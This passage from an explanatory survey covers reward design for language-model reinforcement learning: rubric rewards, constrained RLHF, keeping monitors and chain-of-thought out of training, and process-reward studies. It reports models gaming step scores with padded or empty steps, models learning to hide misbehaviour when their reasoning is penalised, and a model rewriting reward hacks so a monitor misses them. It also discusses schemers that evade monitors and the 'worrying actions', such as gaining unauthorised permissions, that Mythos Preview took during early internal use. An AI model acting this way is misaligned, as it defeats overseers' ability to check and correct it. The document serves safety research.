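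Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argue that rubrics make rewards easier to understand and control. If the letters stop giving a date, the company can see this in the marks for that criterion and raise its weight. An overall score of 6 out of 10 wouldn't show what had changed. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested judges on pairs of medical answers, one approved by practitioners and the other a deliberately altered version. Judges of every size chose the approved answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest improved most.

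Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model with 7 billion parameters on rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria, which stronger models had written from reference answers. Compared with training on a judge's direct 1–10 score, the best rubric method gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training reward and marked the HealthBench answers, so some of the larger gain may come from learning the quirks of that judge's scoring.

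The best method had the judge read the whole rubric and then give one overall score. This did better than adding up separate marks, so the experiment supports writing the criteria down more than it supports the weighted sum. Much of the benefit also comes from giving the judge a reference answer. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, training on a direct score gave 23.9%, adding a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and using a rubric based on the reference answer raised it to 35.9%.

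A weighted sum also lets minor criteria make up for serious failures. Letter B gets half marks despite stating the wrong amount, and letter C ranks first despite blaming the customer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes grouping criteria so that the model earns credit only if it meets all of them. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed serious fault cancels the credit for both the final answer and the other criteria. This is the same gate as in the previous section, but with a different checker.

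When one judge marks every criterion, its blind spots can affect all of them. Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies learn to exploit weak judges even when the rubrics are detailed.

The written weights may also not reflect how much each criterion influences training. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines judges that give graded marks instead of a yes or no. Suppose a judge typically gives 0.9 when a letter meets the first criterion and 0.1 when it doesn't, but gives 0.6 when it meets the second and 0.5 when it doesn't. Even with equal weights, meeting the first criterion adds eight times as much reward as meeting the second. The paper's remedy limits marks to the typical high and low values in the current group of answers.

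Raising a criterion's weight can even lower a model's score on that criterion. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to write formal descriptions of workflows. When syntax received 60% of the reward weight, a Llama model's syntax score fell from 0.926 to 0.662, while a Qwen model's score barely changed.

### Pushing each score only as far as it helps

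Another drawback of fixed weights is that they keep rewarding a score after it has stopped tracking quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried to find the point where a higher score starts to go with lower quality, and to stop there. They call this the score's proxy point.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the model's reply matched a human reply in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as informing or asking a question. The researchers used the average of three other measures of word overlap and three measures of diversity as a stand-in for quality.

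To find the proxy points, they first trained models on one reward at a time, without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. In both cases, the quality measure rose and then fell. They then plotted these runs by both scores and fitted a surface to the quality measure. The surface peaked at a different pair of scores from the two proxy points found separately.

Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this shift to correlation between the rewards. If training for a matching intent also raises METEOR, the best stopping point for one score depends on the level of the other. The experiment used only one pair of rewards, so it couldn't show how the shift changes with the strength of the correlation. But thresholds from the joint surface led to better training than thresholds chosen separately for each reward.

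Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each score to reach its proxy point:

maximise v₀, subject to vᵢ = θᵢ for every component i

Here v₀ measures closeness to the original model, vᵢ is the policy's average score on component i and θᵢ is that component's threshold. To solve the problem, the trainer gives each component a weight μᵢ and works with

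v₀ + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

Training updates the policy to increase this total, and after each round the trainer moves μᵢ in the direction of θᵢ − vᵢ. The intent threshold was 0.48, so the weight on intent rises if the policy scores 0.42 and falls if it scores 0.51. If the weight becomes negative, training pushes the score back down.

This method reached higher final quality than ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten trial runs to choose those weights, as many as they used to find the proxy points. It also remained more stable when they trained for three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% higher or lower made the results worse. In a variant whose weights could not become negative, the intent score drifted past its threshold and the results were slightly worse.

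To avoid the preliminary runs, the researchers also had a search algorithm adjust the thresholds during a single run, checking the quality measure as it went. This saved a lot of compute and worked well. But they warn that few pairs of thresholds were achievable in this task, so the search may have started near a good one.

The study is a small test of the idea, with only two rewards. The researchers chose a quality measure that would fall if either reward was pushed too far, and they did not intend it to reproduce human preferences. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that needing such a measure is a weakness of the method. The thresholds also apply to average rewards, so a policy could meet them with a mixture of gamed and poor replies.

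Later papers have built on the constrained approach. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used it as a baseline with a single learned reward model, and found the proxy point by comparison with a separate "gold" model that stood in for true quality. It also changed how the weights are limited, because the original method kept them high for too long after the policy reached its threshold. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a compact judge on several rewards, increases the weight of components far from a target and reports better results than with fixed weights.

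The original method guarantees at best that the average of the policies produced during training approaches a solution, but developers deploy the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses that gap for training with minimum performance requirements.

Related work uses constraints for safety. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, which maximises a helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score below a limit, and a successor, HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee. The limit in Safe RLHF marks how much measured harm the designers will tolerate. Unlike a proxy point, it can be chosen without knowing where the harm score stops being reliable.

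## The case for keeping some measures out of the reward

Moskovitz and colleagues could tell when to stop raising a score because they had a separate quality measure that neither reward contained. If a trainer added that measure to the reward, the policy would learn to raise it by whatever means worked, and the trainer would have nothing left to check the reward against. Some researchers therefore want developers to reserve some of their best signals for checking what training has produced.

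### What training does to a test

Matt MacDermott's 2025 post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains the loss with a small calculation. Suppose one in ten of a developer's training ideas produces an aligned model, one with the aims its designers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. For 1,000 models, the results are:

| Use of the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned share of passing models |
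|---|---|---|---|
| Only after training | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| As part of the reward | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 10% |

A developer who saves the test for the end discards each model that fails and tries another idea. About 18% of models pass, so getting one that passes takes five or six attempts on average. Half of the models that pass are aligned.

The 10% figure depends on MacDermott's assumption that a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass the test, so training makes that change and leaves the model's aims alone. He thinks this is likely but doesn't claim to prove it. In his analogy, someone wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. If she stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, those who can do it probably speak French. But if she advertises the sentence and the prize on a poster, anyone with a translation program can win.

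Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rough idea of how fast a monitor can lose its value. Anthropic runs a monitor during training to look for reward hacks, and a key component of it caught about 90% of a set of realistic hacks often enough to raise a serious alarm. The company then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reliably detected hacks to make them harder for the monitor to notice. After one attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack still raised the alarm. After up to fifty attempts, with the model able to see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks no longer raised the alarm.

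Anthropic considers the fifty-attempt version unrealistically harsh because Anthropic doesn't train against this monitor. A developer who did train against it would give the model far more than fifty attempts, but probably wouldn't show the model the monitor's reasoning.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* works out what happens when a monitor can't catch everything. Suppose a training method has a 60% chance of producing an aligned model, a 30% chance of producing a schemer (a model that secretly pursues its own aims) that the monitor can catch, and a 10% chance of producing one that it can't. If training removes only the schemers that the monitor can catch, the chance of an aligned model rises to 60/70, or 86%, but the chance of an undetectable schemer also rises, from 10% to 14%. The post concludes that, if the concern is catastrophe, developers should almost never train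 this way, though it also considers that the training might generalise. Discarding the caught schemers and retraining until a model passes would give the same 86% and 14%. If developers watch the monitor without training against it, then in the 30% of cases where it raises an alarm, they learn that something is wrong with the method and can stop.

### Why the chain of thought is the main case

The reasoning a model writes before it answers is an obvious target for process rewards, because it consists of steps. It is also some of the best evidence of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gives two reasons why this reasoning can be informative.

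Models write out their thinking partly because hard tasks require it. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones while the model works out its next word. It can return to the earlier layers only through the text the model has already written, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through that text, which serves as working memory. Models also often write out their thinking from habit, even when the task doesn't require it. Habit offers weaker protection because training can change it without making the model less capable.

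When the reward depends only on the result, training puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. Models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in their reward. METR read the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face and learned that the agents expected someone to check their transcripts.

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they added a penalty to the reward for written reasoning that revealed an intention to misbehave, the model learned to keep misbehaving without saying so. A trainer who looked only at the reasoning would have taken this for an improvement. The result also shows a risk of combining scores, because if cheating still raises the result score, a policy can do well on both scores by changing only what it writes about the cheating.

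Training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding polished answers may make the reasoning more polished too. If human raters see the reasoning, it may influence their ratings and any reward model trained on them. Developers who use the reasoning to find and fix loopholes may also, over many training runs, favour models whose reasoning doesn't reveal those loopholes.

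### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases, the reasoning also reached preference models, which are learned judges and could have responded to its content. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

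Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. Replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance on mathematics problems, so the wording probably didn't contain hidden information that helped it solve them. But in a test where models try to complete a side task unnoticed, its success rate in transcripts with long reasoning was about 3.8%, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Neither result isolates the effect of the error.

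In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counts this as one of three such incidents at Anthropic. An earlier error exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. With Claude Opus 4, the problem seems to have been confusion about whether Anthropic wanted to avoid training against the chain of thought.

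Redwood suggests checking 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. This check has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing every faulty episode if 8% of episodes are faulty, but about a 99% chance if 0.01% are. Developers could also alter only the reasoning in many attempts and see whether the reward changes.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it too had exposed the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, to its graders. It found the error by building a system to detect such exposure and scanning past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories (attempts).

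OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found no effect on its monitorability score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

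Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused about deploying these models. But the tests could have missed small effects. OpenAI found that graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. If the two graders that didn't see the reasoning disagreed 3% of the time, for example, the comparison couldn't rule out that seeing it changed 1% of the scores.

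Redwood describes how an even rarer effect might matter. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. That is 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 attempts in a million. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to stop mentioning this wish while its reasoning otherwise stayed the same, so its monitorability score wouldn't change. Redwood guesses that the training run might have used ten trillion tokens, in which case these attempts would account for about 150 million of them.

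OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately made the reward depend on various properties of the reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model, and the amounts of training tested didn't change those properties. Redwood finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, but notes that rare remarks about bad aims might respond differently. It puts the chance that the accident suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3%. Even then, the reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage, but developers would lose earlier evidence about the model's aims.

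OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September 2026, recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, so graders may still judge the model's actions.

Keeping graders away from the reasoning doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes OpenAI's tests of how well its models can change their reasoning when instructed to. With reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. Inc. Russia's news report on a later OpenAI study says that newer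 models write out less of their reasoning partly because of their architecture, their training methods and efforts to save compute.

Redwood likewise warns against focusing too much on accidental grading. Developers sometimes train new models on text from old ones, which can pass on uninformative reasoning, and rewards for the answer can also affect the reasoning. Either could have a larger effect than the small share of attempts that the graders saw.

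### What withholding a signal costs

Scoring the steps of solutions in mathematics and programming is common. Training on these scores helps developers avoid rewarding lucky guesses and find where a long attempt went wrong. A developer who never trains on them gives up both benefits.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues for more openness to training on proxies for good behaviour, while accepting that this also partly selects for hidden misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues partly agree. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that some forms of process supervision could make models substantially safer, and that a firm rule against training on the reasoning would exclude these. They say a developer might reasonably accept such training if it greatly improved a model's behaviour and made it only slightly harder to monitor.

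A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, uses Bayes' rule to set out the trade:

odds of alignment after a pass = [P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)] × odds before the test

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test. If the test is kept out of training, aligned models pass it 9 times as often as misaligned ones (0.9/0.1), so the odds after a pass are 1 to 1. Suppose instead that training on the test makes every model pass but also produces aligned models 60% of the time. The ratio falls to 1, so a pass is no longer evidence of alignment, but the odds of alignment are 6 to 4, which is better than 1 to 1. This could happen if early training on the test shapes a model's aims before it is capable enough to fake a pass. Neither post offers data on how often that happens.

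Few companies would discard five failed models if each cost billions of dollars to train. Failures also tend to share causes, so after several ideas have failed, the next one probably has less than a 10% chance of working.

Trainers can resolve part of the dispute by distinguishing visible work from private reasoning. Lightman and colleagues scored the steps of the solution itself, which a reader would need in order to follow the argument. Someone can likewise inspect the invoicing agent's edits, whatever the agent wrote to itself beforehand. Scoring visible steps still encourages attempts like C, with its careful diagnosis and wrong totals, but it puts no direct pressure on the private reasoning, so a monitor can compare that reasoning with what the agent did. The agent's diagnosis could be either visible work or private reasoning. If the agent addresses it to the company, it is part of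 the work, but if it appears only in the private reasoning, scoring it would put pressure on the evidence the monitor uses.

After Mythos Preview took some worrying actions during early internal use, Anthropic added training tasks that penalise behaviour such as gaining unauthorised permissions or destroying things to get around an obstacle. These tasks reward the model only for avoiding the behaviour, not for finishing the job, so it has nothing to gain by doing the same thing more covertly. It may therefore be safer to leave the outcome reward out of tasks where a process penalty is meant to stop misconduct.

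Visible and private text are not perfectly separate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. He attributes this mainly to training on outputs rather than to the accidents, because a model that sometimes reasons in its answer may not distinguish sharply between its private reasoning and its answer.

Some recent work questions whether training on the reasoning has to make it less informative. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proposes rewarding reasoning that reveals more about the output. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property a monitor wants to know, such as whether the model cheated. If I stands for mutual information, then

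I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The trainer increases the left-hand side without needing labels for cheating. The monitor needs the middle term to increase, but training could increase only the last term. This would happen if, for instance, the reasoning revealed which variable names the program would use but not that it had memorised the tests. The middle term can't fall if training only ever adds information about the output to the reasoning, which the paper considers a reasonable assumption.

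In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested this objective on three models whose reasoning had become less informative. The objective restored most or all of the lost monitorability, and it also made the reasoning of undamaged models more useful to monitors. Unlike the penalty that Baker and colleagues used, the objective doesn't reward a model for looking innocent. The trainer can also keep the monitor's verdicts out of the reward and use them to check whether the objective is working.

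### Deciding when to stop

The same principle applies to any training run in which the reward is a proxy. At regular intervals, the trainer saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and scores its outputs with a stronger measure that is not part of the reward. If this score falls while the reward keeps rising, the trainer stops and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues check rubric training in a similar way with a panel of separate judges.

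Suppose the company with the apology letters trains on the average score of five judges and has people read 200 new letters from each checkpoint.

| Updates | Average reward | Letters that readers accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 48% |
| 200 | 0.66 | 62% |
| 400 | 0.75 | 71% |
| 600 | 0.81 | 69% |
| 800 | 0.86 | 59% |

The drop from 71% to 69% means little, because each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. By update 800 the decline is clear enough to act on. Waiting until then uses some compute, but the company can still go back to the checkpoint at update 400. The 71% is probably a little too high, since the company chose that checkpoint for its high score, so the company needs to test it on new letters to get an unbiased estimate.

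Choosing a checkpoint is also a form of optimisation, but a weak one. Picking one of five checkpoints uses at most 2.3 bits of information from the readers (log₂ 5). If the same readers instead gave a pass or fail as the reward for each of sixteen letters in each of 800 updates, they could supply up to 12,800 bits, and the policy would have far more opportunity to learn their blind spots. The difference shrinks if the company repeats the whole process many times and adjusts the reward each time to please the same readers.

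Anthropic tries to limit this by using three separate sources of data. When an audit or a monitor reveals a problem, its researchers build a simple test that recreates it, to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix come from a different set of situations. The researchers keep the original audits and monitors out of both steps so they can still use them to check whether the fix works beyond the test.

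Monitorability can serve as a reference score. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers return to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability declines during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The document doesn't give a score at which training must stop.

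OpenAI has also published many of its monitorability tests so that other developers can report comparable results. Published tests can more easily end up in a later model's training data. Anthropic guards against this with canary strings, distinctive pieces of text in public test sets that let developers find those sets and exclude them before training.

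## Do models game the step score when a result score sits beside it?

The arithmetic and the re-scored VersaPRM attempts show that simply adding the step and result scores can reward a wrong attempt more than a right one. In four studies, models trained on a plain mixture of the two scores learned to exploit this, and usually got fewer answers right as a result. Researchers still disagree about which fix works, and about whether a fixed step score improves much on the result score alone.

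### Padding with easy steps

In an early report, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on mathematics questions. They used PPO, which is older than GRPO and uses a second model to predict the reward still to come. A right answer earned 5 points, and a process reward model added a score between 0 and 1 for every step. The process reward model had learned from automatic labels, which counted a step as right if any of eight continuations from it reached the right answer.

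The table shows the share of MATH test questions that the model answered correctly when it always chose the most likely next word. Training ran for up to five passes through the data.

| Reward | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Result only | 30.6% |
| Result plus outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Result plus step scores | 11.2% after one pass, worse later |
| Result plus rescaled step scores | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |
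| Result plus clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Result plus differenced step scores | 30.7% |
| Result plus step scores, clipped and differenced | 31.4% |

The outcome reward model added nothing, probably because it only estimates whether the answer is right, which the answer check already establishes. Training with the step scores left the model worse than it was before. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula" as separate steps, without finding a pattern or a formula. The scorer gave these steps 0.96 or more. Later steps were just single words and an emoji. The attempt earned 146 points in total, while a right answer was worth 5.

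The scorer gave the emoji a low score of 0.20, but adding it still increased the reward. A more accurate scorer would have slowed the padding without ending it, as long as useless steps scored above zero.

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and cuts off anything above zero:

clipped score = min(score − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.9, "Understand pattern" earns 0 and the emoji loses 0.7, so padding never raises the reward and poor steps lower it.

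Differencing pays each step its own score minus the score of the next one. The last step gets only the result, and the step before it keeps its full score. From any earlier step k onwards, the scores then cancel in the way that potentials do:

(score k − score k+1) + (score k+1 − score k+2) + … = score k

Differencing limits how much a model can gain by raising its step scores, but doesn't remove the gain. Each step is credited with its own score and the result, however many steps follow. Unlike with a true potential, the remaining score depends on the step the model is choosing, so it can still change which step is best. If a right answer is worth 5 points, a step that scores 0.5 higher gets as much extra credit as one that raises the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points.

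To test the repairs, the researchers padded a correct solution by hand with lines such as "Step done" and checked that the padding no longer raised the total without limit. Dividing the total by the number of steps worked less well, because it could still favour a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough.

They then tested both repairs together against the result score alone on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When the models always chose the most likely next word, the change in MATH accuracy ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points. When the models sampled their words at random, accuracy rose in all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The repairs turned a severe loss into a small gain, which is good evidence that they stopped the cruder forms of padding. Accuracy can't show whether the models also learned subtler ways to raise the step score while still getting the answer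 right.

### Crediting the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) blames the practice of adding up step scores. Its scorer was trained on the human labels in PRM800K and gave bad steps negative scores, so an emoji would not necessarily have raised the total, but summing still failed.

One nine-step solution from their training shows why. The first three steps set out a plan and scored well. The other six carried it out, and some contained errors. The usual method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The first planning step received 2.54 and the first faulty step −1.07, so the update made planning more likely and calculation less likely. Models trained this way learned to plan without solving. Given a trigonometry problem, one model listed seven stages under headings, each naming an identity that might help, but never substituted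 any numbers.

Their method, PURE, gives the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and gives later steps no credit. In practice it uses a smooth approximation that weights low scores heavily. On the same nine steps, it made every credit negative, and the first faulty step received the lowest, −0.32.

The researchers tried both methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with and without checked results alongside the step scores. With sums, training collapsed at step 25 in both cases. By step 80, the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

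Using the minimum step score held up much longer, but every run that relied on step scores alone was eventually gamed. With the minimum alone, the run was stable for more than 200 training steps, then at step 270 the process reward rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues could see this because they logged the checked results without using them in the reward. The model had begun to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer is given the solution only up to the current step, so its score can't reflect whether the rest of a solution follows.

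The best runs used step scores for all 8,000 training problems and checked results for 800 of them. The table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Results only | Step scores only | Step scores plus results for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

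The mixture of step and result scores beat result scores alone on all three models, which is the strongest evidence here that adding step scores can help. But the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the step-scores-only column doesn't show the gaming that came later in those runs. Nine-tenths of the 5-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where nine more right answers out of 40 raised the score from 60% to 82.5%. The gains on the other two models, of 3.8 and 2.7 points, are spread more evenly across benchmarks.

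"A tenth" also understates the supervision. The scorer depended on the human step labels in PRM800K, which cover problems from the same MATH collection as the training problems. A scorer would probably be easier to game on problems less like those it was trained on.

The mixture was also unsafe at some weights. When the researchers doubled the process rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. Through step 360, no response that the checker marked correct was highly repetitive or hit the length limit. Such responses first appeared at step 361, and accuracy and reward dropped sharply within five updates. The checker looked only at the final answer, so it gave full reward to correct answers even when the responses were highly repetitive.

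Cheng and colleagues conclude that these responses caused the collapse. They tried marking the responses as wrong, but this didn't help much. They report that the model switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which their repetition detector missed. That explanation is plausible, but the fix would also have done little if the repetition were a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause.

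### An editor that kept checking its work

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) studied this question in an agent that takes dozens of turns, rather than the single response a mathematics problem takes. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, using 716 tasks of four types: selecting shots, putting them in order, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions. For the result score, they compared the agent's work with the released trailer, used a judge model, or did both. A second judge model read the agent's actions and marked each turn +1, 0 or −1.

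The trainer standardised each turn's mark against the marks that other attempts at the same task received at the same turn, then added half of that value to the advantage from the result. No turn was credited with later turns' marks, so the summation that Cheng and colleagues blame can't explain what happened next.

At this fixed weight, the process reward kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30 of 50. The agent trained this way averaged 82 turns per task and ran out of its allowance in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 45 turns and 0.3% for an agent trained on results alone. It kept inspecting frames and gathering evidence, and often never delivered the edit.

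The judge's instructions penalised repeated work only if the agent ran the identical command, with the same output, for three turns in a row, and the work was clearly redundant. An agent could avoid the penalty by looking at slightly different frames, and any new information it found could earn a +1.

The researchers then ran a version that kept the weight at 0.5 for 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next ten, and finished training on the result score alone. The table gives the scores on 81 tasks from films outside the training set, with each task attempted four times. The fixed-weight score for ordering shots is calculated from the other figures.

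| Task | Test tasks | Result only | Fixed weight | Weight reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting shots | 14 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Ordering shots | 15 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Trimming shots | 26 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Sound and transitions | 26 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |

Reducing the weight undid most of the damage. The average on the first three task types was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for the result alone. All of that difference comes from ordering shots, which has only 15 test tasks, and scores on the other two types were slightly lower. With one training run per method, a gap of 0.009 is no evidence that the process term helped on these tasks.

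It may have added something to the fourth type, sound and transitions, which took the agent more than 60 turns even when trained on results alone. In the untrained model's attempts at these tasks, the process judge marked 17% of turns good and 36% bad, while on the other types it marked no more than 12% bad. Separate marks should help most where good and bad turns are mixed like this, which fits the rise from 0.201 to 0.293.

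Only a judge model scores this task type, and the same judge supplied the result reward in training, so only the films were new to the agent at test time. The process judge was a different model, but both belong to Google's Gemini family and may share preferences. Someone would have to watch the trailers, or a judge model from outside that family would have to score them, to show that the edits were better and did not just match those preferences more closely.

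The agent also kept some of its early habits. After 20 updates on the result alone, it still used 57 turns and about 100 tool calls per task, and it ran out of its allowance in 6.2% of attempts. The agent that never had step scores made 52 tool calls per task.

The timing also relied on hindsight. Zhao, Cao and Hu chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, and started the new run from that run's checkpoint at update 20. A trainer without a failed run to learn from would need another way to decide when to reduce the weight, such as a reference score.

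### Letting the result choose the attempts

A trainer can also keep step scores out of the reward and use them only to decide which attempts the model learns from. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PROF. For each problem, the model makes eight attempts and the trainer keeps four, half right and half wrong if possible. If five are right and three are wrong, the trainer keeps the two right attempts with the highest mean step scores and two of the wrong ones, chosen either at random or for their low step scores. The four attempts then go into GRPO with only their results as rewards.

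For comparison, the researchers also trained each model on a simple sum of the result score and 0.8 times the mean step score. That weight is low enough that every right attempt still scores higher than every wrong one. Even so, every model averaged lower accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks when trained on the sum than when trained on the result score alone.

| Model | Result only | Result plus mean step score | PROF, wrong attempts at random | PROF, wrong attempts by step score |
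|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Under the mixture, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses grew longer without limit, and the variety of its word choices fell quickly towards zero. Ye and colleagues interpret this as the model gaming the step score with long-winded, repetitive steps that raise the mean. A rule can therefore do harm even if it ranks every right attempt above every wrong one. Training also compares right attempts with each other and wrong attempts with each other, and the step scores decide how attempts rank within each group.

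Filtering was more accurate than using the result alone in five of six comparisons, by 0.7 to 3 points. Part of that gain may come from making more attempts, since the result-only runs made four per problem and PROF made eight. The researchers tested this with another training method, which learns only from correct attempts. Doubling the attempts raised its score from 35.3% to 37.8%, and adding filtering raised it to 39.3%, so more than half of the total gain came from the extra attempts. PROF also led GRPO by almost 2 points when both used the same estimated compute, including the compute for running the scorer.

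The evidence that PROF reduces gaming is weaker. Response length and word variety stayed under control with PROF, which rules out the failure seen with the mixture. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the reasoning behind right answers. It found flaws in 8% of those from the model trained on results alone and 6% of those from the PROF model. The 2-point gap may be real, but the researchers gave no margin of error and left out the model trained on the mixture, where hidden gaming is most likely.

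The filter also separates sound from flawed reasoning less well than its results might suggest. In 2,000 responses from an untrained model, Claude judged that 26% of the right answers rested on flawed reasoning. Discarding the half of the right answers with the lowest step scores removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%.

Relying too heavily on a step-score filter can also reduce accuracy. Ye and colleagues kept four attempts each time but increased the number generated from 4 to 16, which gave the scorer more influence over what the model learned. Accuracy rose and then fell, which they attribute to reward hacking. The fall came later when they applied the filter only to correct attempts. Even though the step score never enters the reward, a policy trained mostly on attempts with high step scores will still shift towards those the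 scorer wrongly rates highly.

Other designs use the result to limit the step scores inside the reward. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that bonuses on wrong attempts can distort training even with filtering. Its method subtracts the average bonus among a group's wrong attempts from each wrong attempt's bonus, so a wrong attempt with a high bonus gains only relative to other wrong attempts. As with HERO's bands, the scorer still determines which failure is reinforced when every attempt in a group fails.

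Liu and colleagues describe Posterior-GRPO, a method for training models to write code, as rewarding reasoning only when the program passes its tests. But a model could still pad the reasoning behind passing programs without lowering the pass rate, so a higher pass rate alone would not be evidence of less gaming.

### An experiment that would settle it

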